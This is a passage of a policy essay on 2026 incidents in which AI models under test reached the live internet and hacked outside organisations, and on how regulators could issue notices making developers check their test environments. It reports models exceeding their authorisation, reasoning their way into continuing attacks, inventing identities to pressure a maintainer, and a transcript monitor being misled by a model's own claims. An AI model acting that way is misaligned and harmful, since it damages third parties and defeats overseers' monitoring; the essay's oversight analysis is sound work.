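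An AI model that reviews another model's transcripts may also be misled by the reasoning in them. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts afterwards to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When the monitor read the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reviewer in the wide search did recognise this incident, but it might have missed a subtler one with equally persuasive reasoning.

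On 31 August, Anthropic published the results of a separate check, in which it ran monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no model that had broken out of its test software. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Reporting these milder faults as well as the serious ones made the review more convincing.

#### What Anthropic changed its mind about

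In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how its models behave. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so treating the real systems as part of the exercise was arguably reasonable. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

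Anthropic's researchers had since re-run the models from points inside the transcripts, with the evidence edited. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so the good outcome in July, which Anthropic had treated as grounds for cautious optimism, may have been luck. Anthropic now described two faults in its models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

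Anthropic corrected itself publicly, which did some harm to its reputation. But for nearly six weeks outsiders had only the milder account. The 31 August post mentioned both behavioural faults but not the fourth incident, which the company had apparently found by then. A company that reviews itself decides when others learn what it found, and Anthropic may have wanted to notify the affected parties first.

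### Meta, Google and a shared contractor

Much less is known about the other developers' reviews. On 5 August, after the news had come out in the press, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Citing people familiar with the matter, Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had got into a company's systems and changed them after an error in setting up the test environment left the model connected to the internet, and that Irregular had worked on the test.

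*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson told Fortune the model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full retrospective once Meta had all the facts. Meta does not appear to have published one since. NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called the company's statement very brief and vague. Meta's public statements do not make clear whether it found the break-in by searching its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, heard about it from Irregular, or had known for some time.

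Google took longer to confirm its incidents. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a press report that Google had confirmed break-ins by its Gemini model at three companies. The break-ins happened in May, during a test that the contractor Irregular ran. Google confirmed them in September, nearly two months after Anthropic had named Irregular and urged others to look for similar incidents. Google may have found the runs in August and not disclosed them, or found them only when reporters contacted it. Only the first would be evidence that Anthropic's call prompted a review.

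Irregular was better placed to search than any single developer. By examining every environment it had built, it could have warned every customer within days, although its contracts may have restricted what it could tell one customer about another. Anthropic told Irregular of the problem on 27 July. On 30 July an Irregular spokesperson said the firm was still conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Irregular also said on X that these risks would require closer cooperation among AI organisations, according to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Irregular does not appear to have published its findings.

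After Anthropic's first post, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". By the end of September four developers had acknowledged incidents, and the report that Willison quotes connects the contractor Irregular with cases at all four. This strengthens the case for a pattern, but its extent is unclear. The common weakness could lie mainly in Irregular's environments, or developers could have the same problem elsewhere and have searched Irregular's runs first because Anthropic had named it.

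Some organisations that test AI models for others also checked their own evaluations. On 31 August METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a fuller update. This short note appeared above an article about two attacks on METR's own systems. Few organisations publish searches that find nothing, so even this brief report is useful.

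| Organisation | What prompted the search | What it searched | What it reported | Time to disclosure | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first review | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | 141,006 cyber evaluation runs | Three incidents, six runs | 7 days from the start of the review; over three months from the earliest of the three | METR, under an agreement announced in September |
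| Anthropic, later searches | Assembling transcripts for METR | The missed transcripts, then about 481 million | A fourth incident | Over seven months from the incident | The same METR investigation |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | One company breached | Confirmed 15 days after OpenAI's disclosure, following a press report; date of the incident not stated | None known |
| Google | Not stated | Not stated | Three companies breached | About four months, after press reports | None known |
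| Irregular | Apparently Anthropic's notice of 27 July | Its own investigation, scope not stated | No findings known | Not applicable | None known |
| METR | Not stated | Its own evaluations, in an initial scan | No evidence of break-ins | 41 days after OpenAI's disclosure | None known |
| Developers that published nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing | Not applicable | None known |

### What silence means

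A developer that published nothing may not have searched, may have searched and found no problem, or may have found an incident and kept it private. The third possibility is realistic because OpenAI did this with one incident, although it had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other websites, and the company chose not to publish this until the press had reported it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI has said there is no clear standard yet for reporting such cases and has promised a framework, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

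An outsider can infer little from a developer's silence, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 30% of developers have had an incident and half of all developers search for one. Of those that search and find an incident, 60% publish it. Of those that search and find nothing, 20% say so. Then 84% of developers are silent. Of these, about 60% never searched, 33% searched and found nothing, and 7% found an incident and did not publish it.

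The chance that a silent developer has had an incident is 25%, only slightly below the 30% chance before it was known which developers would disclose one. Silence therefore gives outsiders little reassurance, but it doesn't prove neglect either, since a third of the silent developers had searched and found nothing. If every developer that searched had to publish the result, even when it found nothing, silence would mean that no search had taken place.

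### The effect of press attention

Developers had unusually strong reasons in July 2026 to search for similar incidents of their own. The Hugging Face break-in received worldwide coverage, and customers were paying attention. An industry analyst told Osmonbekov that companies were giving security more weight when choosing technology partners. A security specialist quoted in the same article was surprised that the developers had not monitored such tests as they ran. A developer that ignored the news and was later found to have had the same problem could expect serious commercial damage.

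An operator reading the NRC's nineteenth notice about gas in pipes faced none of this. Heartbleed is a closer comparison, since front-page coverage of it persuaded most owners of popular websites to act. But only some AI developers are known to have searched in 2026, and only Anthropic published a description of its method.

It also matters that only a handful of companies train the most capable models, that their staff know one another, and that they share contractors. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that what had happened at OpenAI might have happened in its own tests. A small hospital that reads about a drug error at a distant teaching hospital has less reason to suspect that it made the same error.

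The case shows that a company can review itself without a regulator's prompting, since Anthropic began its review before any official body is known to have asked for one. But Anthropic is only one of several companies, and the strongest evidence about its motives comes from the company itself. It would be a mistake to expect the same response to a minor incident that no newspaper covered, or to the tenth incident of the same kind.

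### What officials asked

US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, two days after the company's confirmation, requesting written answers by 7 September. She asked for a time-stamped account of the incident and asked whether staff had monitored the tests as they ran and whether Meta was confident it had identified the full extent of the model's unauthorised access.

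The senator also asked about events before the incident: whether any Meta model had previously obtained unauthorised access to the internet or to outside systems and, if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. Meta could not responsibly answer "no" without searching its records, so the question worked like those in the NRC's bulletin after Byron. It had less force, because a single senator cannot compel a company to reply, and she sent the letter only to Meta. If she had sent it to every developer, it would have been close to an advisory, with unusually good questions.

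She also asked whether the task had been solvable as designed, which matters because models in several of the incidents went looking elsewhere when they could not reach their intended target. Anthropic later asked its outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the challenge could be solved and that the environment had no connection except the one to the model. Every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking had to consider these requests, along with others on monitoring and on stating in the prompt which systems were out of bounds. The requests were in effect a notice to Anthropic's own contractors, which it could enforce by withholding access to its models.

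From late August 2026, the European Commission sent AI developers binding requests for information. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and can fine those that do not answer or that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This is the nearest equivalent in AI to a required-response notice. A developer that falsely claimed to have searched would risk a fine, which is a much stronger reason to search than a competitor's encouragement.

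As with the NRC's replies on gas, the usefulness of the answers will depend on the questions. A developer can truthfully report that it knows of no further incidents even if it has barely looked. The Commission would learn more by asking which transcripts a developer examined, how it selected them, and whether its method detected incidents the developer already knew about. In July, Anthropic could have answered the first question well but not the third, because it knew of no incidents of its own before it searched. Checking its answer to the second carefully might have revealed that transcripts were missing.

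The Commission's requests also make later disclosures harder to interpret. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their first incidents before the requests went out, so the requests cannot have prompted those disclosures. Google confirmed its incidents afterwards, and in September Anthropic published a fourth incident that it had found in August. Press reports, the requests and the example of other developers could each have influenced what companies disclosed that autumn.

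### Who checked the reviews

Anthropic agreed to give METR unusually wide access for an outside group. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, whom Anthropic permitted to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR had earlier written a 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in with partial access to OpenAI's data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the same break-in separately.

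The terms of an outside review matter as much as the reviewers' access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published for METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They stated that it had redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions had changed, and they expected different terms in future. Readers can trust the review more because the reviewers disclosed these conditions, but a company with a veto can block an unfavourable review without anyone outside knowing.

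The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was itself an operator in one case. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had acted without authorisation on the live internet during one of the institute's tests in July. That test had internet access by design, unlike the runs in Anthropic's incidents. The institute and Anthropic published their findings on 23 October, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

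Here the tester and the developer each examined the same event and published at the same time, so each had reason to expect the other to notice an omission. Nothing comparable exists for Meta's or Google's incidents. However, both were analysing an incident they already knew about, and neither was checking whether the other had overlooked other incidents.

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explained that this was separate from METR's work on the break-ins. The first eight weeks of the incident agreement would have ended at about the same time, but METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents since. To test whether Anthropic's searches were complete, METR would need to look beyond the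 four known cases. It could draw its own random sample from the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag, and look for runs in which a model had reached the internet.

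## What an advisory system for AI developers would need

METR could check Anthropic's searches because Anthropic invited it in. As of December 2026, there is still nobody whose job is to tell Meta, Google or smaller developers what to look for in their own records. Laws in Europe and three American states already require frontier developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, or will from January 2027, but none of them sets up a notice to tell other developers what was learned.

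### What developers must report, and who hears about it

Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code sets deadlines and lists what a report should contain. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A separate reporting duty, described in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, applies to the makers of AI systems in high-risk uses.

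The American laws closely resemble one another. The oldest is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

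The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI.

| System | What developers report | To whom, and how fast | Can the lesson go on to other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
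| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks, deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | The code's commitment on incident reporting has no provision for it |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The Office of Emergency Services in 15 days; a suitable authority in 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention developers |
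| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" | A new office in the Department of Financial Services in 72 hours; a suitable authority in 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Critical safety incidents" | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General in 72 hours; a suitable authority in 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state may pass reports to the same kinds of recipient as in California |
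| Frontier Model Forum | Threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances | Other members, with no published deadline | Yes, among members and by choice |

The Forum is the only one of the five designed to pass information between developers. Its members keep their exchanges private, as INPO's do, so outsiders cannot tell whether a warning about the connected test environments was shared through it in July 2026. Contractors such as Irregular, which built those environments, are not frontier developers, so neither the Forum's core membership nor the reporting duties cover them.

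### Why the 2026 break-ins would mostly have gone unreported

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the same deception clause from New York's law.

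No public account of the break-ins describes an injury, or damage anywhere near a billion dollars. Claude did not deceive Anthropic by using a connection that Anthropic had left open. So on a plain reading, Anthropic had no duty to report its four incidents to California, and probably neither did Meta or Google. OpenAI's case is less clear because its agents broke out of a closed environment, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was deception.

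The European code would have covered more of them, since it lists cyberattacks among the breaches developers should report within five days of learning their model was involved. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in July 2025, but the Act's general duty still applies to the company.

All of these reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. Claude's January 2026 break-in came to light in August, and a developer in that position would not have missed any deadline. A reporting duty can also discourage developers from searching for incidents. In the decision rule, it increases d, the cost of having found a fault, because a developer that finds an incident must tell the authorities within days, while one that never looks has nothing to report. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million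 for a later one, but it has no fine for failing to look.

The American reports would also give a regulator little to put in a notice. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether the model was in internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, but it does not have to give the cause. If Byron had reported only this much to the NRC, the agency would have learned that a reactor shut down after a power fault, but not which pairs of phases the relays monitored.

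Signatories of the European code commit to reporting much more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis with the inputs that led to the model's behaviour, and any related pattern of near misses. The analysis can come after the initial report. Signatories update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file the final report within 60 days of resolving it. The initial report also includes the developer's recommendation for how the AI Office should respond, which could be used to start an advisory straight away. Anthropic could have written there what it wrote in public, that other laboratories should check their own runs.

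#### What happens to the reports

Incident reports filed with California are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the section's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The state will publish an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information", the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Aggregation removes most of what an engineer could use. For example, an engineer could not work out which setting to check from a line stating that the office reviewed three incidents of internal use.

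It would also arrive late. The NRC sent out its advisory on Byron 31 days after the event. An incident in January 2027 would appear in California's January 2028 report and, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, perhaps not until January 2029. New York's report will also be annual, starting in 2028, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the office add "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". The office could use that clause to publish lessons, and it could probably also write a separate notice under its power to make rules.

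The California legislators evidently meant the reports for the government. They wrote in their findings that timely reports enable it to monitor, assess and respond to emerging threats. They may have assumed that developers would learn from each other without help.

Illinois has, perhaps by accident, created one useful part of an advisory system, a list of contacts at developers. From 2027, each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving inquiries about the Act from government bodies. English hospitals needed a network of liaison officers before an alert could reach anyone.

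### Proposals for sending the lesson out

Before these laws existed, Kolt, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as to government, so that other developers could manage their own risks better.

Most proposals since then have focused on collecting information. Ortega (2025), in *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime*, proposes that providers notify a government agency of incidents and that the agency take part in amending providers' security procedures. That involvement is closer to an order than to an advisory, and it gives the agency a direct way to correct weak practice. How much it helps other developers depends on whether the agency carries what it learns at one company to the others.

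Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) come closest to proposing a notice in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. For flaws that outside researchers find in AI systems, they call for standard reports, legal protection for the researchers, and shared infrastructure to distribute each report to everyone the flaw may affect. They model this on computer security, where the person who finds a bug often has to warn several vendors at once. The approach suits flaws that someone can demonstrate from outside better than mistakes in a company's private test environment, which outside researchers are unlikely to see.

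Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and identify seven choices a designer has to make, including what happens after a report. They also discuss near misses and how to enable learning after a report. Because the paper is a framework for making these choices, it leaves open who should send advisories to whom.

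The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an information-sharing centre for AI security, which would pass threat information to operators of critical infrastructure. Similar centres in banking, electricity and other sectors already send notices to their members. But the proposed centre would mainly inform organisations that might suffer an attack using AI or targeting AI systems, rather than developers whose own tests might start one.

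None of these proposals deals at any length with how anyone would know that a recipient had searched, a problem that the nuclear and hospital records raise. A New York bill, the State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July, comes closer, although its subject is compliance in general. It would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. Among other things, the verifier would assess whether the developer's statements to the state about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's own findings. If a developer's reply to a notice counted as such a statement, the verifier would check it too.

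### What should trigger a notice

The NRC follows up an event if it seems significant for safety or likely to affect other plants. The second condition would matter more for AI. If a contractor wrongly leaves a test environment connected, the fault is minor in itself, but several developers may be using the same environment.

Advisories triggered only by harm would come too rarely. Anthropic's July review found about one break-in for every 23,500 runs. If, for illustration, one break-in in a thousand injured somebody, a regulator that waited for an injury would wait on average for 23.5 million runs, more than 160 times as many as Anthropic searched in July. It would issue no advisory about the thousand or so break-ins before that. A better trigger would be any case in which a model accessed a system without its developer's authorisation, whether or not it did damage.

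A low threshold would recreate the English hospitals' problem of too many alerts. The NRC's solution is to collect many reports but send few notices, after staff decide which events could happen at other operators. An AI regulator would need the same separation and the staff to do this sorting.

Suppliers should report too, as they do to the NRC. All three state laws let a member of the public file a report, so a contractor such as Irregular could file one voluntarily if its contracts with developers allowed it.

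### How narrow the question should be

A notice that names the contractor and the setting is easy to act on, as the call to Palo Verde was, but it may lead recipients to check only for those details. A developer that had never used Irregular could quickly and truthfully conclude that the notice didn't apply, and leave its own misconfigured machines connected.

The general version, "review the isolation of your test environments", has the opposite problem, because every developer believes its environments are isolated, as Anthropic did until 23 July.

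The regulator can combine them by setting a short deadline for the named item and a longer one for the class it belongs to. The order to Metro-North, with its list of every sharp drop in the speed limit, is a good example of how to define a class. For AI, the equivalent would be every environment that lets a model run commands and should have no internet connection. Staff can list these environments without deciding in advance which ones are suspect.

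The question should also cover how the recipient chose where to look, because a reply that gave only the result would not show mistakes like Amtrak's and Anthropic's.

### What a written reply is worth

If a reply has to include a test result for each environment, and not just the word "completed", someone has to run the tests.

AI developers can also measure how well their search works, which was hard for reactor staff. A developer can plant artificial transcripts of a break-in among the real ones and count how many its software finds. No one thought to check the voltage tests in the obvious equivalent way, by opening a phase on a lightly loaded line on purpose.

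Even a small number of planted cases can be informative. If a search finds all 20 planted cases, the true miss rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 14%. Anthropic's wide search found all four known cases, which by the same calculation rules out only miss rates above about 53%. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble the ones the developer has not found. Planted transcripts are likely to be too easy to find, because their writers will base them on what they imagine a break-in looks like.

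### Who samples the replies

NRC inspectors could visit a plant and check what the licensee had written in its letter. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such inspectors for AI companies. An independent auditor could do this checking, and Illinois will require one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the same bill, started the audits in 2028 and gave the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary. But the audit was to cover the developer's published safety framework, so it would include replies to a notice only if the framework covered them.

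The choice of sample matters as much as the choice of auditor. METR would need a very large random sample to test Anthropic's search. If it read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no sign of internet access, it could conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,000 had such access, which could still be as many as 470,000 transcripts. To lower that limit to 1,000 transcripts, it would have to read about 1.4 million. At ten minutes each, that would take one person roughly 120 years of full-time work, so software would have to do the reading, and the search would again depend on how good the software was.

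Sampling environments takes far less work. If a developer has 400 environments and 20 are wrongly connected, an auditor who tests 30 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The auditor tests each environment by trying to reach an outside server from inside it, and the result does not depend on how anyone interprets a transcript.

The developer's own list may be incomplete, as in the NRC's gas inspections. Cloud bills and contractors' invoices would provide a second list, kept by other people for a different reason.

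### What to protect

State legislators have done more to keep incident reports confidential than to help other developers learn from them. The reports are exempt from public records laws, officials must or may consider trade secrets and security before passing them on, and the annual summaries leave out names. These protections do not strictly forbid an advisory, but a cautious official could easily think they do.

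A notice can leave out most of what a developer wants to keep secret. "A model reached the internet because neither the developer nor its contractor had tested the connection" discloses nothing about the model. Anonymity is harder to provide, because with half a dozen companies at the frontier, anyone in the field could probably guess which one was involved. A regulator therefore could not reliably promise it. The NRC names the plant, which lets engineers elsewhere call a colleague there.

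Security details need more care. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and publicly describing such a flaw before the software's maker had repaired it would help attackers. The settled practice in computer security is to tell those who can repair the flaw first and publish later. A regulator could send developers a restricted notice within days and release the full version after the repair.

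Firms that report what they find need another kind of protection. Palo Verde's licensee paid a fine over gas that it had found itself. The European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

A firmer rule would waive penalties for faults that a developer finds while answering a notice and reports before the deadline. It should not cover false replies or incidents the developer already knew about and concealed. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had barely looked for incidents might use this exemption to defend a reply that it knew of none. That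 would be harder if it had to state how many environments it had tested.

### One notice in three versions

Take the fault that Anthropic found. A regulator wants developers to confirm that test environments are sealed from the internet. As an advisory, the notice might read:

> Models under test have reached the internet from environments that their developers believed to be closed. Please consider whether this could happen in your own environments and take any action you think appropriate. You do not have to reply.

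The regulator will not know whether a developer that receives such an advisory has acted on it unless the developer publishes its findings, as Anthropic did.

The required-response notice would open with the same description and then demand written answers within, say, 30 days:

An advisory would need to require each AI developer to list every environment, including contractors', in which a model could run commands this year and which should have had no internet connection. For each one, the developer would give the date and result of a test that tried to reach an outside server from inside it. A contract, a diagram or an instruction to the model would not count as a test. The developer would report every environment that had a connection, even if no model used it. It would also describe how it searched past transcripts, how it chose which to search, and how many planted cases the search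 found. Finally, it would state what kinds of escape its tests could not have detected.

If each environment takes half an hour, a developer with 400 would need about 200 hours for the tests in question 2. The NRC expected a comparable amount of work, 300 hours, for a reply on gas in cooling pipes. Software could do much of the testing.

The version with sampled verification would keep the five questions and add a paragraph on outside checks. An independent tester would repeat the connection test on randomly chosen environments, compare the developer's list with the developer's bills and invoices, and plant its own transcripts among those being searched without telling the developer which ones they were.

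Four imagined developers show what the regulator would learn each time.

| What the developer did | Advisory | Required-response notice | With sampled verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested everything, found two connected environments and closed them | Nothing, unless the developer publishes | Two connected environments and how staff found them | The same, confirmed |
| Tested only environments from the contractor in the news | Nothing | A list with one supplier on it, which an alert reader might question | The missing suppliers, from the invoices |
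| Did not search | Nothing | Either a late search or a false reply | A false reply, if the sample includes a connected environment |
| Searched transcripts with software that misses most cases | Nothing | A poor score on planted cases, if the cases were realistic | A score that someone else has measured |

The required reply has the most effect on the third developer, which now has to either search or lie. The sampling matters most for the second, whose staff may not have noticed that their honest reply is incomplete.

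A fifth developer would pass all three. Its environments do not reach the outside server when staff test them, but a capable model can find a flaw and break out, as OpenAI's agents did. Under question 5, staff would at least have to write down that the test could not detect such a flaw. To find one, they would have to search old transcripts for signs of a breakout or have a strong model attack the environment from within, which needs its own precautions.

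After the deadline, the regulator should publish how many recipients found a connected environment, so that developers abroad who never received the notice can learn from the count too.

### Objections to the analogy

A formal system may still be useful even though there are so few companies at the frontier. Telephone calls do work, as Palo Verde shows, but Google gave no prompt public answer after Anthropic had named the shared contractor. Having few recipients also makes verification easier. The NRC had about 100 reactors to inspect and took years over the gas letter, whereas a regulator with six or seven developers could check every reply.

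With only seven companies to notify, a regulator could not run a randomised trial of its notices and would have to judge them by what the replies contained. It could also send notices to organisations outside the legal definition. The three states' reporting duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but organisations that only test models, and developers somewhat behind the frontier, can leave a test machine connected just as easily.

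Differences between the companies' systems are a more serious obstacle. Each developer has its own training methods and its own software for running agents, so engineers could reasonably say that another company's failure does not apply to theirs. For faults in a model's surroundings, such as a connection that nobody tested, this is probably the same mistake the imagined screener made after Byron. For faults in a model's behaviour, the objection is strong. In the replays of the UK institute's incident, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than three other models did, so the developers of those models would learn little about their own from a notice describing the behaviour.

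The notice could instead include the scenario, so that each developer could run it on its own models, whereas a nuclear regulator cannot send a broken conductor to every plant. But a developer could then train its model, deliberately or not, to behave well in that scenario, and the model could pass a check that used the same scenario while still having the tendency. The regulator would need to withhold some variants of the scenario for the sample.

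A more practical worry is that a notice about one model's weakness could be out of date before the replies arrived. The nuclear industry took a decade to repair the Byron fault, while an AI developer may replace its leading model several times in a year. But the weaknesses of 2026 lay partly in how companies built and monitored their tests, and those practices outlast any model. They can also deteriorate, as gas returns to a pipe when a crew drains it. An environment sealed in March may be open in May because somebody changed a setting. A good reply would therefore describe an automatic check, before every evaluation, that the environment is still sealed, and an auditor would look for the log of those checks.

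Rival companies may hesitate to talk to each other because competition authorities distrust private exchanges between competitors. American authorities have treated security differently since at least 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An advisory system avoids most of the difficulty because each company writes to the regulator and the regulator writes to all of them. The regulator would have to keep release dates, prices and plans out of the notices. An agreement among developers to delay their models would raise different legal issues, but a notice about sealed environments does not need one.

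Rivalry also affects what companies report. A company might report a competitor's contractor to embarrass the competitor, or withhold a finding that a competitor could use in its marketing. The regulator can't remove these motives, but it can make withholding findings less attractive by publishing all recipients' results on the same day.

A Chinese developer that does no business in Illinois or the European Union has no duty to respond to regulators in either place. Verification abroad would need an agreement between governments, and an incomplete system might leave out the least careful developers. These problems limit the required-response notice much more than the advisory, which anyone can read. Publishing a notice in several languages would cost little, though its effect on readers with no duty to respond would be impossible to measure and probably modest.

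The likely regulators also have little experience investigating AI failures. California and Illinois send reports to emergency agencies, and New York sends them to a financial regulator. The NRC had many reactor engineers and still did not see what its reports of failed phases implied until the incident at Byron, so a new office with a handful of staff would miss more.

A regulator could buy or borrow the knowledge. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, so its agency could hire people without waiting for a budget. New York's bill would have the state accredit verifiers with technical expertise from 2029. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models and has had an incident itself. Three state offices that receive reports of the same event could also compare them, which New York's law expressly allows in its clause on other governmental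 entities. Still, a regulator can hire auditors to check answers more easily than it can hire someone to notice that two unremarkable reports describe the same weakness.

The NRC could compel answers after Byron because it could suspend a licence, and no AI developer in these jurisdictions holds one. From January 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement identifies the company and its owners and does not cover safety. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and a large frontier developer by definition has revenue above $500 million.

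Fines for a false reply could still be enough to make operators search. Using the decision rule's illustrative figures, a reluctant operator would search only if the expected penalty were more than $104,000. If a state applied its $1 million maximum for a first violation to false claims of having searched, and its checks always caught them, it would have to check a little more than one reply in ten. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models much more, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

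Threats of this size are useful only if the regulator can tell a false reply from a poor one. Davis-Besse's operator did not answer honestly even though the regulator could suspend its licence.
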